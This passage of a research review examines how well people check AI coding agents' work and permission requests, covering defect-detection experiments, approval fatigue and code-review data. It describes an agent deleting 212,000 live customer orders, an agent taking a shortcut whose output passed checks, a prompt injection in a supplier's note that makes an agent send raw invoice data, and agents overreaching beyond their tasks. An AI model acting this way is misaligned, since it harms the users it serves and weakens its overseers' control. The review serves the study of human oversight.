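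People most often failed by checking the agent's work without looking for a specific problem. In 23 tasks, participants only did generic checks, such as rerunning the existing example or asking the agent to "check" its work. One participant mostly copied the instructions into the chat and asked the agent to handle edge cases. By contrast, another participant noticed that the supplied example for the tags task didn't vary capitalization, wrote a test that did, and saw the program fail.

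Asking the agent to check itself can help, but if it misunderstood a requirement when it wrote the code, it may misunderstand it again during the check. Many developers now also get their background knowledge from AI. One respondent in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), which followed developers over time, called AI assistants "my first source of information". Someone who works this way may have little independent knowledge to help them spot a bad check.

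Dissanayake and colleagues do not sort the failures into noticing, judging and stopping. Regrouping their counts this way gives two quite different answers, depending on how one classifies people who chose the wrong test.

| How the review failed | Tasks | If not obtaining the evidence is a perception failure | If choosing the wrong test is an interpretation failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran only the mandatory checks | 6 | Perception | Perception |
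| Did only generic checks | 23 | Perception | Interpretation |
| Examined a different risk | 5 | Perception | Interpretation |
| Produced revealing evidence but misread it | 5 | Interpretation | Interpretation |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 | Intervention | Intervention |
| **Perception / interpretation / intervention** | **43** | **34 / 5 / 4** | **6 / 33 / 4** |

Under the stricter rule, which ignores why the evidence was not obtained, 34 of the 43 misses are failures of perception. If we count the two defects fixed by other routes as having passed every stage, the pass rates are 37 of 71 (52%) for perception, 32 of 37 (86%) for interpretation and 28 of 32 (88%) for intervention. On this count, perception has both the most failures and the lowest pass rate.

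These participants' failures could instead be counted as failures of interpretation, because they were looking at the code and had the list of requirements but lacked an idea of how the program might go wrong. With that grouping, the pass rates become 92% for perception, 49% for interpretation and 88% for intervention.

Choosing between the two groupings is a matter of definition, so more data of the same kind would not settle it. The choice also matters less in practice than it appears from the numbers, because under either grouping, 28 of the 43 misses came from people who tried to check but picked a check that could not work. They needed help working out what to test, and that help would be the same whether it is called help with perception or with interpretation.

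Even under the stricter rule, 34 is probably too high a count of perception failures. A participant who ran only generic checks may have read the faulty line and thought it was fine, in which case she noticed the evidence but misread it. The researchers tracked eye movements but analysed them as averages over a whole task, which don't show who read the line with the `<=`. Deciding which checks were generic also took judgement. When a second researcher independently coded about a quarter of the participants' messages and test code, the two researchers agreed 75% of the time.

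Intervention failures were rare under both groupings, but the experiment made intervention easy. Participants could edit the code themselves or ask the agent to do it, and nobody was using the program yet. A reviewer whose agent has already deleted 212,000 customer orders is in a much worse position. Even in the experiment, recognising a defect was sometimes not enough, as the four failures show.

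The design also made the defects hard to perceive. A silent defect passes the checks by definition, so reviewers could find one only by deliberately looking for it. If a permission prompt showed the address of the live database next to the delete command, reviewers would need to search much less, and a larger share of the remaining misses might come from misreading the address or approving the command anyway. The 34, 5 and 4 are therefore a poor guide to errors in plain view.

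### Confidence, time and skill

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the program met all the requirements. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they had missed a defect, they answered 4 or 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect (4.30 against 4.12 in the first round, and 4.22 against 3.94 in the second). A second review limited to programs with a confidence rating of 3 or lower would have covered only 9 of the 43 faulty ones.

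Participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions, and these ratings were more informative. Sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they fixed the defect. But the ratings were useful only for comparing a person's own tasks, because people who generally rated themselves highly did not spend more time or run more tests than people who gave themselves low ratings. The ratings may also partly reflect the discovery itself, since finding a bug gives a participant good reason to think she was thorough.

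People sometimes know that they are not checking. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI before the experiment, and one described their own lapses as "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. Others noticed their lapses only afterwards, including one who became more careful after an AI system cited an article that did not exist.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the program once they had found the fault, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes would have helped the others fix the defect. Participants also spent longer on the class-times task, where one of 12 fixed the defect, than on the billing task, where nine did (an average of 8.7 minutes compared with 6.1).

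The amount of activity was an even worse guide, since neither typing speed nor the distance participants moved the cursor distinguished success from failure. When participants fixed the defect, they had spent 62% of the task not typing, compared with 43% when they didn't fix it. They may have been reading or thinking, but the logs are not enough to confirm it. Heart rate and breathing were not useful signs either, and neither were eye movements once the researchers compared each participant only with themselves. Tracking clicks and keystrokes would therefore have been a poor way to judge the quality of the reviews.

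Programming skill did matter. Self-described beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The direction is plausible, though, because someone who has written many programs has probably seen a boundary error like the `<=` before. Experience with AI agents had no measurable association with success. The less experienced programmers were not correspondingly less confident, which is worrying because coding agents let people produce programs they could not have written and may be unable to check.

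### What happens after people see a failure

Participants fixed 18 of 35 silent defects in the second round, compared with 10 of 36 in the first. They went beyond the mandatory checks about 92% of the time in both rounds, but the quality of their checking improved. They produced revealing evidence in 20 tasks, up from 15, and read it correctly in 19 of those 20, compared with 11 of the 15 in the first round.

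Between the rounds, the researchers had shown participants how their first three programs performed. One participant, who had expected all three to be right, learned that one had failed and suspected "a trap in the questions". That suspicion may explain some of the gain, as may practice with the interface and task format. After adjusting for differences between tasks, the improvements in recognising and fixing defects were statistically significant, but the increase in revealing evidence was not (p = 0.078). Participants' confidence did not become a better guide to whether the work was good. People outside an experiment also seldom get a list of the errors they have just missed.

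A visible failure might work as a similar warning. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. This suggests, but doesn't establish, that a failure makes people careful and that one success is enough to make them careless again.

The evidence for this is weak. Only six people supplied the 11 tasks, and the two groups' tasks differed somewhat, although the difference in results remained significant after the researchers adjusted for each task's difficulty. The fall to 9% is also larger than a fading warning would explain. Participants who had not yet seen a visible failure in the round fixed about 39% of silent defects, and people should return to roughly that level if the warning simply wore off. Perhaps a success after a failure is especially reassuring,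 or perhaps those six people happened to do badly. An experiment that deliberately varied the gap between failures, with many more participants, could distinguish these explanations.

### How different is real work?

Several features of the experiment probably made people better at catching errors than they would be at work. Each program was one short function, so nobody had to find the right file among hundreds. Four of every six programs were faulty. Real agents are usually right more often than that, so reviewers at work have less reason to expect an error. Participants also wore smart glasses that recorded them.

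The low stakes have the opposite effect. No customer would receive a wrong bill, and one participant said that the tasks felt unimportant and that they would have checked a serious one more carefully. It is hard to say which effect is stronger. The paper also gives no false-alarm rate for the correct programs, so we can't tell whether the people who caught more defects were better at telling good code from bad or just more suspicious of everything. The improvement in the second round is ambiguous for the same reason.

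Interviews with working developers partly make up for this artificiality. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Most were very experienced, and nearly all used agents several times a week. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, so the group was far from representative of the profession. If anything, these developers should have been better than average at checking an agent.

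They still relied on shortcuts, and some treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One said that test results were easier to review than the code itself. Another argued that developers would not need to read the code if the tests fully captured what the product was supposed to do. That works only if someone establishes that the tests are complete, which most participants in the experiment failed to do. An agent that writes both the program and its tests can also build the same misunderstanding into both.

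Other developers checked the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. In the ticket seller's case, the plan might have read "delete old test records", which was what the engineer wanted. The mistake was in the database address, which the plan would not have shown. Many also skimmed summaries and lists of changes for anything that looked out of place. Hardly anyone watched the agent while it worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this was because developers had divided the work into small pieces that the agent finished quickly. Not watching would be riskier with an agent that runs for hours.

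Developers had the most trouble interpreting an agent's work when they didn't know the subject well. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit". But even a complete review can't catch a mistake that the reviewer doesn't know Go well enough to recognise. Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and trusted the result more when they agreed. Agreement is some evidence that the result is correct, but it is weaker if both agents tend to make the same mistakes.

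Developers also had trouble correcting agents. One found that correcting an agent halfway through a task did not get it back on track, and that it was better to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. Others pointed out that every fix requires another review, because the agent may change unrelated code and introduce defects into parts the developer has already approved.

One developer took no shortcuts and read and approved every line, because colleagues might have to make decisions that depended on knowing exactly how the code worked. The interviews show that some skilled people take shortcuts in paid work, but not how often those shortcuts let an error through, and developers could describe only the missed errors they had since discovered.

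### A right answer from the wrong method

Checking only the result can fail even when the result is correct. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society, describe their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on ordinary research tasks. (Passi also worked on the interviews with developers, so the two studies are not fully independent.)

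In one task, an agent had to analyse videos of fruit flies and compare how fast they moved when a small light was on and when it was off. The accepted method is to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the flies. The agent instead used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the scientists at first counted the run as a success. They discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

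A reviewer could have found this problem in the trace but not in the output, where the numbers were right. The method would have failed on any group whose best-recorded fly was unusual.

A second example from the laboratory involved an error that changed the output but was almost impossible to see. The task was to label whether a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air in each video frame. Some of the software numbered the frames from zero and some from one. An agent that passed data between the two without adjusting the numbers would shift every label by one frame. The program would run without error messages, and the graph would still look reasonable.

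The lead researcher had a good quick check for this kind of analysis. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so their lines on the graph should rise and fall in opposite phase. If they don't, an earlier step has gone wrong. But the lines can still alternate when every label is off by one frame. The check addresses a different risk, like the five checks in the programming experiment in which participants tested something relevant but still missed the defect.

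Unlike most reviewers, the biologists knew the correct method, and the purpose of their project was to examine agents' work. For other people, reading the trace may be impractical. Passi and Singh cite a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, that asked which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to produce the names of two cities. Reading the messages would take about half an hour, longer than a user would need to check the answer with a list of birthplaces and a map.

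### The effort of checking

Careful checking takes effort, which helps to explain why people look for shortcuts. Guangrui Fan and colleagues tried to measure that effort in *When Help Hurts*, a study presented at CHI 2026, a human-computer interaction conference. According to a review by CHI 2026 map, 60 participants did three Python tasks. The researchers compared working without AI to using the same model in three ways: suggestions inside the code, a chat window, and structured prompting. They combined several signs of checking and repair into an index of "verification load", including failed runs, pauses, rewritten code, switches between activities and the time before the program first compiled.

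With the AI tools, participants reported a lower workload, finished faster and wrote more correct programs. But their stress and fatigue rose during the tasks, and the verification load statistically accounted for part of the increase. This suggests that reviewers may get worse at checking as the day goes on, though Fan and colleagues did not test that directly, and nearly all the work took place in a single session.

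*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI assistance increased the workload of people trying to understand existing code. It attributes the increase to their having to compare the AI's account with their own while still having to understand the code. This is compatible with the finding of a lower workload if that saving comes from not having to write the program. A person who reviews an agent's code is mainly trying to understand it, so her situation is closer to the 2026 experiment. More experienced programmers in that experiment read code more efficiently without AI, but experience did not reduce the extra workload of using AI.

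Being responsible for the result can add to the effort of checking it. Practitioners interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) said they verified and justified AI output because they would have to answer for it. One went through results line by line for this reason and found the work harder than before, partly because being able to do more with AI created pressure to do more.

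## Do people read and understand permission requests?

A permission request should be easier to check than a finished program, because it usually concerns one action and needs only a yes or no. But an agent may make dozens of requests a day, and each one interrupts the reviewer's other work.

For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a Manual mode in which it asks for permission before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. Commands that only read, such as one that lists the files in a folder, run without a prompt. A sample prompt in Anthropic's documentation contains a short description, "Run the test suite", the exact command, `npm test`, and a question about whether to proceed. The user can answer "Yes", "No", or "Yes, and don't ask again", which covers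 commands that begin the same way. A "No" ends the agent's turn unless the user adds a comment, in which case the agent takes the comment as the reason for the refusal and keeps working.

Answering "don't ask again" approves later commands as well as the current one. For a shell command, the approval applies to every later session in the same project. Suppose the engineer at the ticket company had once given this answer for all commands starting with `psql`, a program that sends instructions to a database. The command that deletes the orders would then run without a prompt to alert her.

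*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and open-source systems, found that the only alternative to constant requests that commercial agents tend to offer is having another AI system do the checking. Anthropic made this the default for most users in 2026, so a classifier now handles many of the requests that people used to see.

### What a 93% approval rate can tell us

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August 2026, the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic describes approval fatigue, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they approve.

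A high approval rate doesn't show that anything has gone wrong. Suppose users answer 10,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful, and approve 93% of them. The 700 refusals could include all 10 harmful requests or none. Users would have wrongly refused 690 of the 9,990 sound requests (6.9%) in the first case and 700 (7.0%) in the second. Reviewers who catch every harmful request can therefore have the same approval rate as reviewers who catch none, and almost the same false-alarm rate. Even if we knew that all 10 harmful requests had been approved, we would not know at which stage the reviews had failed.

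A refusal doesn't always mean that someone spotted a danger. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, recommends that permission systems distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. This distinction matters when interpreting Anthropic's finding that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of its individual requests. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that people scrutinise plans more. That is plausible, but a plan also contains more to disagree with, and a user may reject one because she would rather do the work another way.

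The approval rate also leaves out every action that triggered no prompt. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point either turned prompts off or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off. The least cautious users may therefore contribute few of the recorded approvals. But routine commands that users have pre-approved are missing too, so it is unclear which way the figure is biased.

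### A direct test on Android phones

Research on phones has come closer to measuring the stages separately. In 2011, Android showed users a list of the permissions an app requested, such as reading their contacts, before they installed it. They could accept the whole list or cancel the installation. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues examined whether users noticed, understood and acted on these lists. They based their questions on Wogalter's model of how people process warnings. They surveyed 308 users online and ran a laboratory study, held in a coffee shop, with 25 more.

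In the survey, 17.5% of respondents said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. People may exaggerate how careful they are, so the researchers also asked the coffee-shop participants to install a coupon app on their own phones while describing what they were reading. Afterwards, the researchers asked them what had been on the permissions page. All 24 people in this analysis had clicked through the page, but only 4 (17%) had looked at the permissions. Another 10 knew about them but had not looked, and the remaining 10 (42%) did not know that the page listed permissions, including two who thought it contained legal terms.

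Comprehension was also poor. The survey asked respondents three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allowed. Only 8 of the 302 people who answered all three got them all right, and on average people got 21% right. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct option and no incorrect ones. About half of the answers included at least one correct option.

The permission to make phone calls appeared under the large heading "Services that cost you money". Thirty people knew that it let an app place calls, but 27 thought it let the app charge their credit card. Those 27 had probably noticed the heading but misinterpreted it.

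Multiplying the 17% who paid attention by the 3% who answered every question correctly would be a mistake, because the comprehension test included people who would never have looked at the list. Respondents who said they had looked at permissions got 30% of the questions right, compared with 19% for the others. Only the 30% score matters for the chain model, and it is still low.

Felt and colleagues did not study motivation because most users had already failed to notice or understand the permissions, and only four people in the laboratory study had looked at them. But motivation can affect who looks. Among the survey respondents with the strongest privacy concerns, 40.5% said they had looked, compared with 13.9% of the rest. Some of the apparent failure to notice permissions may therefore come from people not caring enough to look.

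These percentages do not apply directly to coding agents. Developers know more about software than the average phone owner, and a command about to run is easier to picture than a list of things an app might do later.

### Habituation and a planted command

Three of the 10 people who knew about Android's permissions but did not look at them said they used to. One said, "I just stopped doing that." Another participant had worried about apps tracking her location until she saw how many requested permission to do so. About 90% of apps displayed permission warnings at the time, nearly always without any visible consequence.

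Habituation is the decline in attention to a signal that is repeated and usually harmless. It differs from deciding to trust the agent, because a habituated user may still believe that every prompt matters but find that she has pressed "Yes" before reading one. Eye tracking or brain imaging could measure this decline, but approval records can't.

One remedy is to make dangerous requests look different from routine ones. In 2008, Serge Egelman and colleagues used Wogalter's model to examine two popular browsers' warnings about phishing sites, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. Felt and colleagues summarise the study's recommendations as distinguishing severe warnings from milder ones, telling users what to do, and removing jargon. A distinctive appearance mainly helps people notice a warning, plainer language helps them interpret it, and telling them what to do helps them act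 on it.

Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous request that looked like all the others. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one ordinary permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it, and testers did not know which behaviour the study was measuring. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

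This experiment is much stronger evidence than an approval rate, because every approval in it was a failure to catch a dangerous command. The danger was also in the text on the screen, so no tester missed it for lack of information. The experiment doesn't show why testers approved the command. Some may not have read it, and others may not have understood it or may not have cared, since the code wasn't theirs and they had little to lose. Anthropic also presented the result as a reason to replace manual approval with its own product.

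The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with habituation, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Someone who approves everything without reading is also more likely to get through 50 prompts.

We can roughly estimate the testers' sensitivity by assuming they refused 3% of harmless prompts, the same rate at which ordinary users refuse prompts of all kinds. Their d' would then be about 0.8 and their c about 1.5. They would be about as bad as Ben, in the earlier example, at telling dangerous commands from safe ones, and even more reluctant than Ana to refuse.

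### When the prompt leaves out the danger

Even a careful reader can approve a harmful request if it looks harmless on its own. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice data into a file called `report.csv`. Several steps later, the agent asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, but the file contains raw data instead of only summary totals.

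Hossain and colleagues had volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Three of the interfaces they compared, with 20 people using each, gave progressively more information:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Comprehension score | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
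| Also the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |

Many of the misses with the shortest prompt were thus perception failures that more vigilance would not have fixed. The fuller prompts helped participants tell safe requests from unsafe ones (d' rises from about 1.3 to 1.6 between the first row and the last), but part of the improvement came from participants also being readier to refuse (c falls from about 0.75 to 0.35). Even with all the facts on the screen, they approved about a third of the unsafe requests, either because they overlooked the relevant line in the log or because they did not see what it implied. Reviewers at work could miss a larger share, since few of them expect half of all requests to be unsafe.

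People may also approve actions that go beyond what the user asked for when the request is in plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 34 people from outside the software industry to approve or deny 18 actions during a simulated day of emails and travel. Seven of the actions overreached in this way. The prompts described each action in everyday words, including any recipient or amount of money. Participants took about eight seconds per decision and approved the overreaching actions 40.3% of the time.

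The 34 people distinguished between requests. Thirty let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Approving the call isn't clearly a mistake, since a traveller might want it made. Letting the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet, as 12 people did, is harder to defend.

Another 35 participants in Yan's experiment first wrote their own rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They mostly chose "ask", which put off the decision until a prompt appeared. They then saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but 60% of the actions that went beyond the task still went through, mostly because the participants approved them when asked. If the number of prompts were the main problem, this group should have done better. But Yan recruited some of the group later, without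 random assignment, and even 18 prompts is few compared with the number a developer sees in a working day.

### How approval changes with experience

Over several months, people become more willing to approve agents' work. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people as they reviewed pull requests (proposed code changes) from AI agents in open-source projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Reviewers also commented on specific lines of code 22% less often in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first tenth. In the same projects, the approval rate for pull requests written by people did not rise.

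Yu and colleagues consider habituation under a growing workload the most likely explanation, but they could not measure whether the agents' code had improved. Better code would also lead reviewers to approve more and comment less, so the drop in comments does not establish habituation as the cause. The effect is also modest. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a study of similar data, estimates it at a quarter of a standard deviation and suggests that this may be too small to show in the wording of reviewers' comments.

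As Claude Code users gain experience, they more often let the agent run without manual approval, but they also interrupt it more. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, compared with more than 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

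That is probably part of the explanation. But users who approve each step can refuse at the prompt, so they have less need to interrupt, and some of the extra interruptions may replace refusals. Most interruptions had little to do with preventing harm. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive. The interruptions show that some experienced users are paying attention, but they don't measure how many harmful actions those users catch.

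### Is it reasonable to approve quickly?

People may approve quickly because reading every request would waste their time. We can make a rough estimate from Hossain and colleagues' results, again supposing that 10 in 10,000 requests are harmful. The fullest of their three prompts took about 22 seconds longer to answer than the shortest, or 62 hours longer over 10,000 requests. Reviewers using it would catch about two more of the 10 harmful actions but wrongly refuse about 420 more sound ones. That is more than a day of continuous reading for each extra harmful action caught. The fullest prompt would be worth using if the harm were the loss of 212,000 customer orders, but not if it were an overwritten scratch file.

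This is a good argument for reading selectively, but not for approving everything quickly. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions on its public programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The share among permission requests may well be higher, because harmless reading often needs no permission. If it were the same, spending the extra 22 seconds on each of the 80 irreversible requests would take a reviewer half an hour.

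Practitioners already try to do something like this. Salerno and colleagues found that how closely practitioners checked an action depended on its consequences and the importance of the task, as well as on trust and time pressure. But a reviewer can't recognise which 80 requests deserve her attention if she doesn't read them. In Anthropic's experiment, 86% of testers approved clearly dangerous commands.

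A good record can also stop being relevant without the reviewer noticing. The engineer can learn very little from two hundred harmless deletions on the test copy about whether a deletion on the live database is safe.

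## Where do code reviewers miss defects?

Programmers were checking each other's work long before AI agents existed, and they usually have more time for it than someone answering a permission prompt. A programmer submits a change as a pull request, and a reviewer reads the diff, which shows the lines added and removed in each file. The reviewer comments on any concerns, then approves the change, asks for corrections or blocks it. The change normally becomes part of the program only when somebody merges it.

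Researchers can plant a defect in a diff and count how many reviewers comment on it. They can also change one condition at a time, such as where the defect appears or what reviewers are told, to learn something about the stage at which the reviewers who didn't comment failed.

### The last file in the list

GitHub and similar tools list changed files alphabetically, and most reviewers start at the top. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) examined 219,476 pull requests from 138 open-source projects and found that files further down the list received fewer comments, even after adjusting for the size of the changes. Fewer comments alone don't show that reviewers missed more defects in those files, because, as *Does Order Matter?* (2026) warns, review activity differs from review effectiveness.

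Fregnan and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment in which 106 people, most of them software developers, reviewed a change of five short files. They weren't told that the first and last files each contained a bug. One bug denied customers at membership level 2 a 10% discount meant for levels 2 to 4, because the code tested for levels above 2. When the file with this bug came first, 34 of 56 people (61%) found the bug, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when the file came last. The other bug doubled the shipping cost of British orders. When the file with that bug came first, 26 of 50 people (52%) found the bug, compared with 24 of 56 (43%) when the file came last, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

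The extra misses at the end of the list are probably failures of perception, because moving a file does not make its code harder to understand. Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Six minutes is still plenty of time to read 46 lines, so some people may have read the discount rule when they were tired and seen nothing wrong with it, which would be a failure of interpretation. Position also can't explain why 39% missed the bug when its file came first. Asking the reviewers would not have revealed much about the effect of position, since 73% thought it had made no difference to whether they found the discount bug.

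### Looking at the fault without recognising it

Eye tracking can show whether people looked at the lines they got wrong. Correia, Pinto-Albuquerque and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Industrial Cybersecurity Training*, recorded 12 security professionals as they searched five pieces of code, each with a known flaw. All 12 found the SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker slip database commands into an input field. Only two found the out-of-bounds write, in which a program stores data beyond the memory set aside for it. Yet the participants looked at the lines with the out-of-bounds write for an average of 51 seconds, compared with 23 seconds for the SQL injection.

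Across the five flaws, people who missed a flaw looked at the faulty lines for longer, on average, than people who found it. Most of those who missed one evidently looked in the right place. However, the researchers' gaze heatmaps suggested that successful participants had spent more time on the vulnerable code for most of the flaws. The study had twelve participants, too few to resolve this inconsistency.

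*Challenging the Eye-Mind Link Hypothesis* (2025) reports a similar result for students looking for errors in programs. The gaze maps of students who picked the right line looked much like those of students who picked a wrong one, although the two groups differed statistically in two of the three exercises. A student could look near the error and then flag a different line.

Reviewers may also read code differently when they believe an AI wrote it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) gave 32 practitioners code written entirely by people, with parts labelled as the output of a fictional AI tool. Participants looked at the labelled parts for longer, by up to 60% where the code was complex. The distance their eyes jumped between points did not change, which the researchers interpret as equally thorough reading. The researchers didn't measure whether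 participants found more defects in the extra time. In *How Readable is Model-generated Code?* (2022), by contrast, programmers gave less visual attention to code from GitHub's Copilot assistant than to code they wrote with a human partner. Those programmers were writing software rather than reviewing it, so both results can be right.

### Attention or knowledge?

A reviewer who misses a security flaw may not have been thinking about security, or may not know what the flaw looks like. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, tried to separate these explanations. They had 146 people review a code change that accepted users' input without checking it, in a system for managing employees' holidays. In one version, the input went straight into a database query, which made SQL injection possible. In the other, a user could enter a negative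 quantity and benefit from it.

After the review, the researchers told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what or where it was. Those who had missed it could look again.

| Flaw | Reviewers | Found at first | Found after the warning | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 80 | 52 | 13 | 15 |
| Unchecked quantity | 66 | 14 | 7 | 45 |

The 20 people who found the flaw after the warning must already have known enough to recognise it. Most of them said they had needed a reminder to think about security. They included almost half of those who had missed the SQL injection, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked quantity. The other 45 could see the code and knew it contained a vulnerability, but still couldn't identify it. Some mistook an ordinary bug in the same code for the vulnerability. Most of these 45 more likely misinterpreted the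 code than failed to pay attention, although ten people blamed a lack of attention.

No group got a second look without a warning, so extra time may account for some of the gain. It probably doesn't account for much, because none of the 70 people who first missed the ordinary bug, which the researchers had planted to check participants' effort, found it on the second look.

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) added the missing comparison by giving the instruction before the review. They randomly assigned 150 people to four groups, which all reviewed the same 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. After a database error, the code wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old algorithm that attackers can break.

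| What reviewers received | People | Found the logged password | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Instruction to look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Instruction and a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Instruction and a 7-item checklist tailored to the change | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Reviewers given an instruction had eight times the odds of finding a vulnerability, which the paper describes as being eight times more likely to find one. The probability rose by less, with the share who found the MD5 problem roughly tripling.

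The instruction contained almost no information about either flaw. If it changed only what reviewers looked for, the extra catches came from people who could already interpret the evidence but had been failing to perceive it. The chain model then gives a rough upper limit for perception without the instruction of about 7% for the logged password (3% divided by 46%) and about 35% for MD5 (21% divided by 61%). These are upper limits because some reviewers probably still overlooked the evidence after the instruction. The 7% is very uncertain because it depends on one person's catch.

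Participants' explanations fit this difference between the flaws. Uninstructed reviewers who missed the logged password mostly said they had been concentrating on something else or had overlooked the code. Those who missed MD5 most often said they lacked the knowledge.

Part of the gain may have come from the instructed reviewers commenting more readily, and neither experiment reports how often they objected to sound code. The instruction may also distract reviewers from ordinary bugs. If a manager told them to watch for security, then speed, then readability, they might not focus on any of the three.

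Both checklists contained items that pointed to the two flaws, but neither produced a significant improvement over the instruction alone. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points. A checklist also can't help much if the reviewer doesn't understand the answers to its questions. One participant with a checklist noticed MD5 but misjudged it, having "estimated during the review that it was a good choice".

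### How many agent-written changes does anyone review?

In all these experiments somebody read the code, but for many agent-written changes there is no record that anyone did. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in fairly popular open-source repositories. They found no review for 61%, and AI alone had reviewed 59% of the rest. That leaves about 16% with a human review.

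Duma and colleagues also compared agents' and people's changes within the same repositories, where at least one person had reviewed 30% of the agents' changes and 31% of the people's. The low overall figure for agents therefore seems to come largely from their use in projects where human review is rare, rather than from people neglecting changes because an agent wrote them.

In those shared repositories, however, about a quarter of people's comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% of their comments on changes written by people. A reviewer who tells an agent to correct one line has intervened, but may not have considered whether the rest of the change is sound.

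Review is more common in AI developers' own projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers open-source repositories from 224 organisations, reports that someone other than the author had formally reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-written changes was typically eight percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people caused it. The review rate for people the study calls "fleet operators" fell below 30%, but it had been only about 50% in early 2024, before the researchers could detect any AI-written changes.

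These rates depend heavily on the definition of a review. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) counted any human comment as a review, and only 1,249 of 11,048 closed agent-written pull requests in larger repositories had none. The records also omit private checks, such as when a developer reads every line her agent wrote before submitting it.

### A company that doubled its output

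The best account of how review changes as agents write more code comes from a single medium-sized software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of its developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44. By the end of the study, the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI.

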